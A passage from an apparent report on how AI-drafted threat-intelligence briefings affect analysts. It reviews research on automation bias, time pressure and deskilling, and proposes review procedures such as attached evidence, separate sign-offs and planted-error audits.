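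The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in training. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and it would be in real life. But in the experiment both sources were wrong equally often, because the researchers had assigned the label and the correctness of the advice separately. An analyst might similarly check a draft less carefully because an employer has approved the model, even when the draft is wrong.

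Two features of the design probably make over-reliance look rarer than it would be in CTI. All participants gave an answer before seeing the advice, whereas an analyst who receives a finished draft may never form an independent view. The advice was also wrong about half the time, far more often than a useful drafting tool would be. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

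The experiment didn't test for omission errors. Like threat analysts, the cadets expected to answer for their judgments, but a cadet could confirm an answer from the shape of a wing.

### Experiments that varied the time

The aircraft studies gave respondents either seven or ten seconds, but the effect of the time limits is hard to isolate because the researchers also hid parts of the aircraft to make some rounds harder. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. That might be because they had less time, saw less of the aircraft, or always did the harder rounds last.

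*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test. In it, 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. They did this first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. In both rounds they judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown.

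The researchers counted how often wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgment. A judgment was correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells that a common genetic test needs. Experts gave up a correct judgment in 19 of 280 estimates (about 7%) without the countdown and in 19 of 280 with it, so time pressure had no visible effect. But the sample was small, and by a rough calculation the result is consistent with a true increase of up to four percentage points.

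Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far each expert moved towards the AI's estimate:

reliance = |*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|)

Here *I* is the expert's independent estimate, *A* is the AI's and *F* is the expert's final one. An expert who first said 30%, saw an AI estimate of 50% and settled on 40% would score 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). In this example, those averages would give final estimates of 39.6% and 40.8%.

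When wrong advice did overturn a correct judgment, the final estimate was off by an average of 28 percentage points under the countdown and 19 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But each average comes from only 19 widely varying cases, so chance could easily explain the gap. Some of the judgments may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the AI, because an expert who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, won't always give the same answer.

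Experts had some reason to rely more on the AI under time pressure. With AI, their average error fell from 15.3 to 12.2 points when they had a countdown, and from 13.6 to 11.7 points when they did not. But the advice was less useful for deciding whether a sample reached 25%. It moved experts from the wrong side of that line to the right one 29 times, and from the right side to the wrong one 38 times. A team that tracks only average quality could miss a similar problem in its briefings, such as better summaries combined with worse attributions.

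More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Across four levels of experience, from under five years to over 15, each step up lowered reliance by about 0.06, as much as the countdown raised it. By contrast, van Gerwen's students with security experience agreed with advice more than those without it. Professional experience may well affect reliance differently from a student's first exposure to a field.

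The experts' tendency to lean on the AI when hurried probably carries over to CTI, but the size of the effect doesn't. The ten-second countdown affected quick visual judgments, but it was too short for anyone to open a source, so it couldn't affect the choice between checking a claim and skipping it. The experts could also compromise between two numbers, while an analyst can lower the stated confidence in an attribution but can't pick a midpoint between two possible attackers. The images also came with annotations that a pathologist had verified, and briefings seldom come with verified answers.

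Other research on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, describes an earlier experiment in which people were more likely to move away from an AI's wrong predictions when they had more time. It also describes one in which people under time pressure decided faster, and about as accurately, when the AI's advice came before their first decision. This offers some support for starting from a draft when time is short, at least for tasks much smaller than a briefing.

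Some researchers treat it as settled that time pressure makes people rely more on AI. *Offloading Score* introduces a measure of that reliance. To validate it, the researchers gave 20 people one hour and another 20 people four hours for the same programming tasks. They assumed that the shorter limit would increase reliance and tested whether their measure detected the increase. The experiment is therefore a test of the measure and only weak evidence about time pressure.

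Pressure can also make people rely too little on automated systems. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

Higher stakes don't seem to make people better at spotting bad AI advice. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who faced higher stakes took longer over their decisions. They still deferred to wrong AI recommendations at least as often as the others, and perhaps more often, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Participants who took longer rejected more of the wrong advice, but also more of the right advice. The researchers didn't control how long each person took, so harder cases may explain part of this pattern. An analyst given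 an extra hour to review an important briefing might catch a false attribution, but might also delete a sound forecast.

A countdown also doesn't closely resemble the time pressure of a busy workday. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases. Similarly, CTI analysts are usually short of time because they have other reports to write. Rosbach and colleagues write that research mostly links automation bias to multitasking, but that it also occurs when people have a single task, possibly because the output is hard to verify.

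## Whether junior analysts lose writing and sourcing skills

Experience helps reviewers decide which claims to check, and analysts gain much of that experience by writing briefings. A recruit whose first drafts all come from a model may never gain it. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens in CTI or SOCs. The closest evidence comes from programming and medicine. People who let a model do an unfamiliar task learned little from it, while those who used the model to understand the task learned about as much as people who worked without one. The evidence that experienced professionals lose skills is weaker and contradictory.

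### What a junior analyst learns by drafting

Suppose a junior analyst has to answer the hospital director's question from the three sources, without a model. She has to decide how far to trust each one, for example by checking whether the security firm investigated the intrusions or is repeating someone else's account. When she writes about who was responsible, she finds that the firm named nobody. She may still write "Slate Heron" because of the two shared addresses. When her editor asks how she knows, she looks up the addresses and learns that hosting companies rent the same address to many customers. She will probably remember this because she tried to defend her claim and failed.

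An analyst who starts with the model's paragraph doesn't see that anything is missing, because the paragraph already supplies a name. She can still learn about hosting companies by checking the claim, but only if she doubts it. Her editor also learns less about her, because a weak draft she wrote herself would show what she hasn't understood, and a model's fluent draft doesn't.

Other parts of the job teach much less. For example, a junior analyst who lets software do the copying in SOC tickets probably loses little skill.

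### Losing a skill, never learning it, or not using it

People use "deskilling" for several problems that need different tests and different remedies.

| Problem | What it might look like in a CTI team | How to detect it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Losing a skill | An analyst who used to write good briefings unaided now struggles to | Compare unaided work now with unaided work from before |
| Never learning it | A recruit who has only edited drafts can't build an argument from five sources | Compare recruits who learned with and without a model |
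| Having it but not using it | An analyst sources claims well in an exercise but approves drafts unread | Compare exercises with everyday work |

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "deskilling" only for losing a skill that someone once had. It describes this as the most visible kind of harm, because a person's earlier assessments show what they could do. A recruit who never learned to source a claim has no earlier result to compare against. Brown and Sfakianakis already thought analysts' writing was underdeveloped, so a manager who sees weak writing in 2027 can't assume AI is the cause.

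More practice should help an analyst who has lost a skill, but it won't help one who writes well and has only ten minutes to approve a draft.

### What happened to experienced doctors

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 procedures, at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The examination date determined whether the software was on, so the doctors still did some colonoscopies without it.

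The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

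The researchers did not compare these centres with any that never introduced AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so the doctors may have been in more of a hurry.

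The colonoscopies done with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, also below the 28.4% rate without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the software partly made up for a decline in the doctors' own detection. But the numbers could also be lower because the later patients had fewer adenomas.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections that critics have published. One is that the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly. This objection is weak, because the average fell by 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is close to the 21% fall in the detection rate. The study was too small to measure the change in the average precisely. A better objection is that doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, although these are rare.

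In a reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described it as designed to generate hypotheses. Mori also took part in a larger Norwegian study, which ran from 2021 to 2025 and found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients in the first phase and 27.2% in the last. The confidence interval for the change in odds ranged from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. In the Polish study the odds fell by 31% after adjustment, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely, although the two studies counted different growths.

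Both studies could be right, because the Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. In that case, the Polish doctors still had the skill but weren't using it fully, perhaps because they had got used to waiting for the software to flag something.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary from October 2025, describes a third study, by Okumura and colleagues, which also found no decline in unaided detection over three years. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. The study took place at a single centre, and its team included developers of the software.

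*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, treats the Polish result as a signal that needs testing, which seems right. The result is also weak evidence about junior analysts, because the Polish doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and a recruit has far less.

### What happened to people learning something new

An experiment on programmers is more relevant to recruits. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All but four had been coding for at least four years. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with the library and were told to work as fast as they could. A random half could ask GPT-4o for help, and it could write complete, correct answers to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

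The group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it 67% (p = 0.010), according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research. The gap in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 percentage points instead of 17. The AI group was about two minutes faster, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.391).

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the part of the quiz most like reviewing a draft. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. They had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is less certain than the main result.

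They also watched screen recordings to see how people used the model.

| How people used the model | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
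| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

Weighted by the number of people, the average score is 33% for the top three rows and 69% for the bottom three, which is slightly above the group without AI. People who asked only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who had the model write everything, but scored 26 points higher.

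People chose their own way of working, and those who asked why a piece of code works may be people who learn well anyway. The groups were also tiny. For both reasons, the results don't show that juniors should just ask for explanations. To test that, researchers would have to assign people at random to ask for answers or explanations.

The quiz came right after the tasks, so the experiment measured what people learned in an hour, not what they could do a year later. But Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with tools that need fewer questions from the user. Their participants had to work out what to ask, while a CTI analyst whose software puts a finished report in the queue does not.

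Other studies have similar findings but provide weaker evidence that AI is the cause. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the final round, but people who find puzzles hard are presumably also more likely to ask. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a change in how newer competitive programmers practise that is consistent with AI use, but its tests could not establish that AI caused it.

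The evidence on writing is thinner. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which people wrote better social media posts, performance reviews and emails with AI, but did not keep the improvement when they later wrote alone. They learned nothing lasting from the better texts, but this doesn't mean that their own writing got worse.

Shen and Tamkin also cite a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues, in which knowledge workers reported less mental effort and less confidence when they used generative AI. They point out that such surveys can't show cause. People can also put less effort into a task without losing skill, and those who feel less confident may just be more aware of the difficulty.

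### The case for giving juniors a model

Novices often gain the most from AI in the short run. Shen and Tamkin cite research on call centres, consulting, legal questions and writing in which less experienced or less skilled workers tended to benefit the most. In Norway, the seven less experienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of patients before they had AI and 39.5% while using it, which benefits patients whether or not the doctors learn anything.

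The gain did not measurably last. Without AI, the trainees' rate was 36.3%, practically the same as at the start once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in that last phase, so the study could have missed a modest gain or loss. Trainees might also be expected to improve over the nearly two years the study had been running, even without AI, so the flat result could mean that AI prevented some learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on their own, but it was based on past records of only six doctors.

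A model can also answer questions that a recruit is too embarrassed to ask, or that nobody has time to answer. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews about junior software developers, one of whom described AI as "a tutor that's there for you". Most participants nevertheless thought they learned less deeply this way than by reading, searching and making mistakes. When a CTI recruit has to read a report about an unfamiliar kind of attack, getting a quick explanation and checking it is surely better than giving up.

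In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that people who hand part of a job to a reliable tool practise that part less and can give more attention to the rest. They don't consider this harmful as long as institutions preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or wrong. An analyst who saves an hour of drafting could spend it searching for newer evidence, which is how she would find Norvane's November notice. But in a team that is short of time, her manager may well fill that hour with another briefing.

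### Who will review the drafts in ten years

If only experts can spot the errors in a draft, a team that stops training juniors will eventually run out of reviewers. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) makes this argument about security work in general. If AI does all the basic scans, tickets and log analysis, the industry loses the work that would have trained its future experts. The paper has no data on whether this is happening.

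The word "only" is too strong. A recruit who opens the security firm's report will see, without any expertise, that it names no attacker. But it takes experience to know that a shared address is weak evidence, or that a vendor's September notice may be out of date. The physicians who sent planted errors to patients show that even experts are far from reliable.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) connects the problem to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does, the less prepared its operators are to step in when they have to. The people Thurner and colleagues interviewed had similar fears about SOC analysts.

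The loss would be hard to see at first. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a formal model in which workers move up skill levels through effort and slip back at a constant rate. AI assistance makes them more productive at every level but also leads them to put in less effort, so fewer move up, and average productivity can fall in the long run.

A simplified version with two levels, applied to a team, shows how slowly this works. Let *l* be the share of juniors who become experts each year and *m* the share of experts who leave, with a junior replacing each one. The share of experts in the team then settles at

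*l* / (*l* + *m*).

Suppose a company has 30 analysts. Each year half of its juniors become experts, and a tenth of its experts leave and are replaced by juniors. The company will settle at 25 experts. If reliance on AI drafts then cuts the share of juniors who become experts each year from a half to a tenth, the number of experts will eventually fall to 15, but it will still be 23 after one year and 18 after five. These rates are invented, and nobody knows how much drafting with a model slows juniors down, if it does. Most CTI teams are also much smaller, and a team of three with one expert would have none left if that person resigned.

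Senior staff may not notice when juniors stop learning. In 12 of the 13 accounts in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, basic questions no longer reached senior developers because AI answered them. Seniors still got questions about the project's conventions, business rules and architecture. This saves seniors time, but they used to learn from the basic questions what a junior didn't know.

### The competence shadow

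*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gives a formal account of how a draft affects its reviewer. It is about safety engineers, who list the ways a machine could hurt someone. The "shadow" is everything an engineer would have thought of alone but misses after reading the AI's list.

Let *h* be the share of hazards that an engineer would find alone and *a* the share that the AI finds. If the AI drafts first and one engineer reviews, the share they find together is

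*Q* = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *r* × *h*.

Here *r* is the fraction of the engineer's normal ability that survives. Siddique obtains it by multiplying four factors:

- 0.8, because the draft narrows what the engineer considers,
- 0.3, because 70% of the effort goes into checking what the draft contains,
- 0.7, because engineers drop some findings that the AI didn't also make, and
- 0.6, because managers cut the time available.

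The result is about 0.10. With *h* = 0.85 and *a* = 0.65, the engineer and the AI together find 68% of the hazards, while the engineer alone would find 85%. In the same model, an engineer who works first and then asks the AI for gaps finds 90%.

Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured the four factors in safety engineering, but Bono's phishing experiment allows a rough check. Analysts without AI caught 83% of the attacks that the tool wrongly called harmless, while analysts who saw the tool's verdicts caught 54%. About 0.65 of their ability therefore survived (*r* = 0.65), more than six times Siddique's value. With this *r*, the formula gives 84%, and the harm from drafting first almost disappears. If the analysts' time is also cut by 40%, as Siddique assumes, the formula gives 77% and the harm returns.

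The answer for briefings may be somewhere in between. Bono's analysts had the suspicious email in front of them, but an analyst reviewing a briefing can't tell from the text which sources the model missed.

Other assumptions are doubtful. The model treats ability as proportional to time, although people usually find the obvious problems early. It also counts only what the reader misses, so a draft is not penalized for naming the wrong attacker. The paper wrongly states that drafting first is safe by this measure if the AI finds at least 74% of hazards; its own formula gives 84%. The paper's pessimistic conclusion about drafting first therefore depends on the AI being much weaker than the engineer.

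The model holds human skill (*h*) constant, so it doesn't cover experienced staff being replaced by novices, but *h* can be changed to show the effect. If a novice who finds 50% alone replaces the engineer who finds 85%, the result without AI drops by 35 points. With an AI draft, it drops from 68% to 67% using Siddique's numbers, and from 84% to 76% using the value from Bono's experiment. A team could lose most of its expertise, and a manager who judges it by its finished reports could see little change until the AI fails at something.

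### How teams could train juniors

The simplest response is for juniors to write some briefings without a model. van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well people perform with and without it. In another letter published with theirs, Levartovsky and Kopylov propose such sessions for trainee doctors, along with structured tests of competence. None of them tested the idea. It fits with Shen and Tamkin's finding that people who worked without AI learned more, but their participants spent one hour with a programming library, so the result doesn't show how many unaided briefings a recruit needs.

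Old cases are probably the best practice material for CTI. A recruit could get the sources that were available on a given date, write the briefing, and defend each judgment to an editor who knows what came out later. She could then compare her briefing with a model's draft from the same sources. This takes the editor's time, which is what teams have least of, so a small team might manage one exercise a month.

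The other exercise is to find flaws in a report that somebody has altered. *An Educational and Validation Tool for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, by Janku, Xiao and Caris, presents VeraCTI, software that could support this. It looks for articles that confirm or contradict a threat report, checks the report's addresses and file fingerprints against databases, has a language model estimate how likely the report is to be misleading, and explains its reasons.

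VeraCTI correctly identified 96% of 50 reports invented by language models and 88% of 50 real reports, but only 78% of 50 real reports in which researchers had changed important details by hand. It sometimes classed real reports about new threats as false because few other sources had covered them yet.

The altered reports are the most useful for training because flawed AI drafts, like the Slate Heron paragraph, are usually mostly right. A recruit who practises on wholly invented reports might learn to spot fake reports rather than find the wrong sentence in a mostly accurate one.

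Janku and colleagues suggest VeraCTI for universities and SOCs but did not test it on learners, so there is no evidence that it improves anyone's judgment. It could even make judgment worse, because a recruit who pastes in a report and reads the score skips the checking she was supposed to practise. To get that practice, she would have to mark the suspicious claims herself before looking at the software's answer.

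Teaching recruits about AI's weaknesses is probably not enough by itself. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. A recruit can know that models invent attributions without knowing that two customers can rent the same IP address.

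## Review procedures that keep the analyst's judgment real

A review procedure can save analysts time and help show them where to look, which telling them to be careful doesn't do. It can do this because it determines what they see first, which claims they check and how much work it takes to object. Researchers have tested some of these procedures, but mostly on small tasks with volunteers, and apparently never on threat briefings.

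### Small details change what people accept

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues cite, shows how much such details can matter. Participants checked emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. About half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as wrong, while the others also had to enter the right one.

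The people with the extra work accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was therefore slightly higher (68% against 66%), though the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis. This is less alarming than the abstract suggests, but it is still a bad trade for a threat briefing, where a false claim that gets through usually does more harm than a needless rewrite.

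Drafting tools have the same imbalance, since an analyst can accept a draft with one click but has to write the briefing after rejecting one. A team can reduce this imbalance by letting analysts drop a doubtful item or send the draft back to the model with a one-line objection.

Participants caught 82% of the errors that involved garbled digits, but 31% of those they could recognise only by applying the task's rules. Offering a small bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no real difference. People with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate, though fewer than half of the participants answered the survey about attitudes.

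### Evidence attached to each claim

In a draft with attached evidence, each claim comes with either the passage that supports it, along with the source and its date, or a note that no source supports it. This is meant to reduce commission errors. In the Slate Heron draft, the sentence about Norvane devices would come with the security firm's own words. The group's name would come with two matching lists of IP addresses, so the analyst could see at once that the firm had named no attacker.

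Evidence differs from a model's explanation, which may persuade people to accept a wrong answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. An attached passage should therefore be short and come directly from the source, because a model's paragraph about why the source supports the claim gives the analyst one more thing to check.

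Software can do much of the review work. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a workflow for AI-assisted social science that gives mechanical tasks to ordinary code and leaves judgments to people. For a briefing, code could confirm that a quoted passage appears in the source and that the dates and addresses match those in the source. A similarity score is a poor substitute because it barely changes when a month is wrong.

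Attached evidence doesn't help analysts find omissions, because a missing sentence has no passage attached to it. Fox and colleagues found that model-based checkers were also weakest at detecting omissions in clinical notes. It makes sense to have software check the draft's contents while the analyst looks for missing information.

### Writing a judgment before opening the draft

Before opening the draft, the analyst reads the main sources and writes two or three sentences that answer the reader's question. She then looks for differences between her answer and the draft. This is meant to preserve her independent view, and it also helps her catch omissions, because her notes may contain something the model left out. It takes perhaps five to ten minutes per important item.

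Such devices, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, make people think before they can accept an answer. The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave the right advice 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others used designs that made them wait or think first. The table shows what the 199 people in the analysis did when the AI picked the wrong ingredient.

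| Condition | Followed the wrong advice | Chose the right ingredient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

Forcing helped, but people without AI still did much better on these cases. Across all cases, though, people with AI did better than those without it (56–57% versus 42%). For the full decision, which included choosing a replacement, forcing reduced over-reliance only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance.

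Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people who judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among participants who don't much enjoy demanding thought. Threat analysts probably enjoy it more than most people, but that may not help at the end of a long shift.

The order of information seems to matter. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people read some background, saw an arbitrary number, and then estimated a quantity. The average estimate covered about 51% of the distance from that number to the truth when the number came first, and 68% when it came after the background. The paper's stated effect size is smaller than these averages imply, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A draft is also more useful than an arbitrary number, but an analyst who reads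 the name Slate Heron before the sources could easily be pulled towards it in the same way.

A team can also reverse the roles, so that the analyst writes and the model comments. *AnchoredAI* (2025) compared a chat window with a tool that ties each AI comment to a specific passage of the writer's text. Writers who got the tied comments pasted fewer words and made more selective edits, and their revisions were about as good. Reversing the roles may be better for briefings that name an attacker, but it loses much of the time that an AI-written draft saves.

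### Separate sign-offs for facts, assessment and recommendation

An analyst who clicks a single "approve" button accepts a draft's date, attribution and advice about what to install all together, though they may be sure only of the date. According to *Think Before You Accept* (2026), most commercial AI writing tools let people accept all suggestions at once by default.

With three sign-offs, the analyst approves each part by answering its own question:

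- Facts: does the attached passage support the claim?
- Assessment: what does this judgment assume, and what else could explain the evidence?
- Recommendation: is this still the current advice, and can the reader follow it?

The division is meant to catch weak judgments that reviewers accept because the facts around them are sound. The analysts in the university SOC already did this when they kept a draft's text but rejected its verdict. Nobody seems to have tested whether formal sign-offs work better than that habit.

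In a partial test of asking reviewers about assumptions, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered "what if" questions about changing a step, some answered both kinds, and some got no questions. The group that considered assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but its advantage was statistically significant only against the "what if" group, not against the group that got no questions. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, yet the people who answered them accepted the most flawed drafts.

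The paper's second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, ranks the four groups by accuracy in exactly the opposite order. In this analysis, the questions about assumptions cut the odds of an accurate review by more than half (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). The analysis also makes the tasks with planted errors look easier, although the raw figures show they were harder. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. If so, the questions more than doubled the odds of an accurate review, but otherwise they did harm. Until someone settles this, the case for asking about assumptions rests on common sense.

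Each extra sign-off takes a minute and can also make analysts review less carefully. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests wear people down until they approve by reflex. Three sign-offs on a page are probably tolerable, but if there were 25, one for each claim, analysts would click through them without checking.

### A second reader

A second reader is there to catch errors the first one missed. Suppose each reader independently catches 60% of errors. Out of 100 errors, the first reader misses 40 and the second catches 24 of those, leaving 16. But if the second reader relaxes because they know a colleague has approved the draft, and catches only 20% of the remaining errors, 32 are left.

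Two readers can also miss the same errors without influencing each other. Suppose half of the errors are easy to spot, like a garbled date, and each reader catches 90% of them. The other half are hard, like a weak attribution, and each reader catches 30%. Each reader catches 60% overall, but most of the errors left for the second reader are hard ones.

| Second reader | Caught by the first | Caught by the second | Escape |
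| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, with all errors equally hard | 60 | 24 | 16 |
| Independent, but weak on the same errors | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| Reassured by the first approval | 60 | 8 | 32 |

These rates are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who started from machine suggestions made errors that followed a pattern, while people working unaided made more random ones. They also warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when both have seen the same suggestion. Approval of an AI draft by two reviewers is therefore weaker evidence than two separate analyses that reach the same conclusion.

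The remedy is to give the second reader only the director's question and the sources behind the most important judgment, without the draft or the first reader's verdict, and have her write her own answer. For the Slate Heron item, that could take five or ten minutes. A colleague with different knowledge, such as a network engineer who knows how hosting companies assign addresses, would be better than a second analyst with the same training. Many CTI teams have only one or two people, so they may have to borrow someone from the SOC, and only for a few items a week.

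### Deeper review for higher stakes

A team that can't review everything thoroughly has to choose. Cisco's threat-intelligence pipeline, which covers attacks on AI systems, has a documented way of choosing. As *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* explains, software collects material every night and gives each source a score:

*P* = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) / 3

*T* stands for the priority of the attack techniques, *M* for that of the affected models or applications, *S* for the source's credibility and *E* for how easy the attack is to carry out. Sources that score above a threshold go to analysts, and the rest go to an archive. After the model writes its report, analysts check the technical details against the original source, look for cases that would cause false alarms, and correct the text in a web application.

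The platform saves the model's reports directly to an internal knowledge base, where analysts finalise them. Engineering and product teams can search the same knowledge base, so a colleague could act on an unreviewed report unless it is clearly labelled as unfinished.

Cisco's score ranks threats, but the depth of a review should depend on what happens if the briefing is wrong. Reviewers should spend more time on a claim that would lead the reader to spend money, switch something off or stop worrying. Bono's results show that reassuring claims are easy to underrate, and a draft that reports no relevant threat is tempting to skim. The team should therefore use the reader's question to decide how closely to review the draft, before anyone sees it.

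People don't automatically sort their effort this way. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants had to oversee an AI system that graded tests. Most started by regrading everything themselves. Later they proposed looking for the critical cases, such as a student who failed because the system gave too few points.

### Planted errors and random audits

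An editor can occasionally put a known error into a draft and see whether the reviewer finds it. This measures over-reliance directly, but it needs a safeguard, such as a hold on releasing the briefing until the editor has removed the error. Reviewers should know that the practice exists, or they will lose trust in the editor when they first discover it.

It takes a long time to estimate a reviewer's catch rate from planted errors. If she catches 6 of 10, her true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. At one planted error a week, it would take seven months to reach 30, and catching 18 of those would still leave a range of 41% to 77%. The errors must also resemble a model's real ones. Beck's participants caught most garbled digits but few conceptual mistakes, so a test made up of wrong dates would make every reviewer look better than they are. To test whether reviewers notice omissions,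 the editor can withhold the newest source from the model.

Bono and Biro both used planted errors to measure professionals. Neither tested whether regular planting keeps reviewers alert, though that is a reasonable hope.

In a random audit, an auditor checks briefings that have already gone out, working from the sources before reading each briefing so that its wording doesn't influence her. If 4% of filed briefings are flawed, a team would need to audit 74 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one. At one audit a week, that would take nearly a year and a half. Small teams will learn more if they audit high-stakes briefings first, but then they can't treat the result as an error rate for all their work. They should also recheck a few rejected drafts, because nothing else reveals whether analysts are rejecting sound ones.

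### Logs of edits and rejections

A useful log records what the analyst did with the facts, the assessment and the recommendation, and why. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much the final text differs from the draft and how often people open the sources, and comparing how often people rely on an output with how often it is correct. Source clicks are probably the most informative measure for a CTI team, because a reviewer who approved an attribution without opening any source can't have checked it. However, a click doesn't prove that the reviewer read the page.

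Logging a decision must take the same effort whether the analyst accepts or rejects a suggestion. A form that requires a reason only for rejections would repeat the imbalance in Beck's experiment. *Think Before You Accept* describes a better design, in which students had to write a brief justification for every suggestion they accepted or rejected.

Managers can also make a review log unreliable by setting targets for it. Analysts will make trivial edits if managers want to see edits, and will stop objecting to drafts if managers want a high acceptance rate.

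### What public rules add

Editors can use written standards to decide what to look for. ODNI's analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, date from 2007 and were last approved in June 2023. They include nine requirements for how analysts reason and write. Five cover sources, assumptions, uncertainty, alternatives and the reader. Under the other four, analysts must argue clearly, explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones, make accurate judgments and use visuals where they help. ODNI also wants analysts to name signs that would change their minds.

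| What the directive asks of analysts | The Slate Heron draft | What an editor could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put the main message first | Opens with the attribution | Open with the November update and the password reset |
| State any assumption that holds up the argument, and what follows if it is wrong | Assumes that shared addresses mean the same attacker | Write the assumption down, then remove the name that depends on it |
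| Name signs that would change the judgment | None | Add that finding the group's own malware in the hospitals would strengthen the link |
| Explain changes from earlier judgments | None | If yesterday's briefing recommended the September update, say that the advice has changed |
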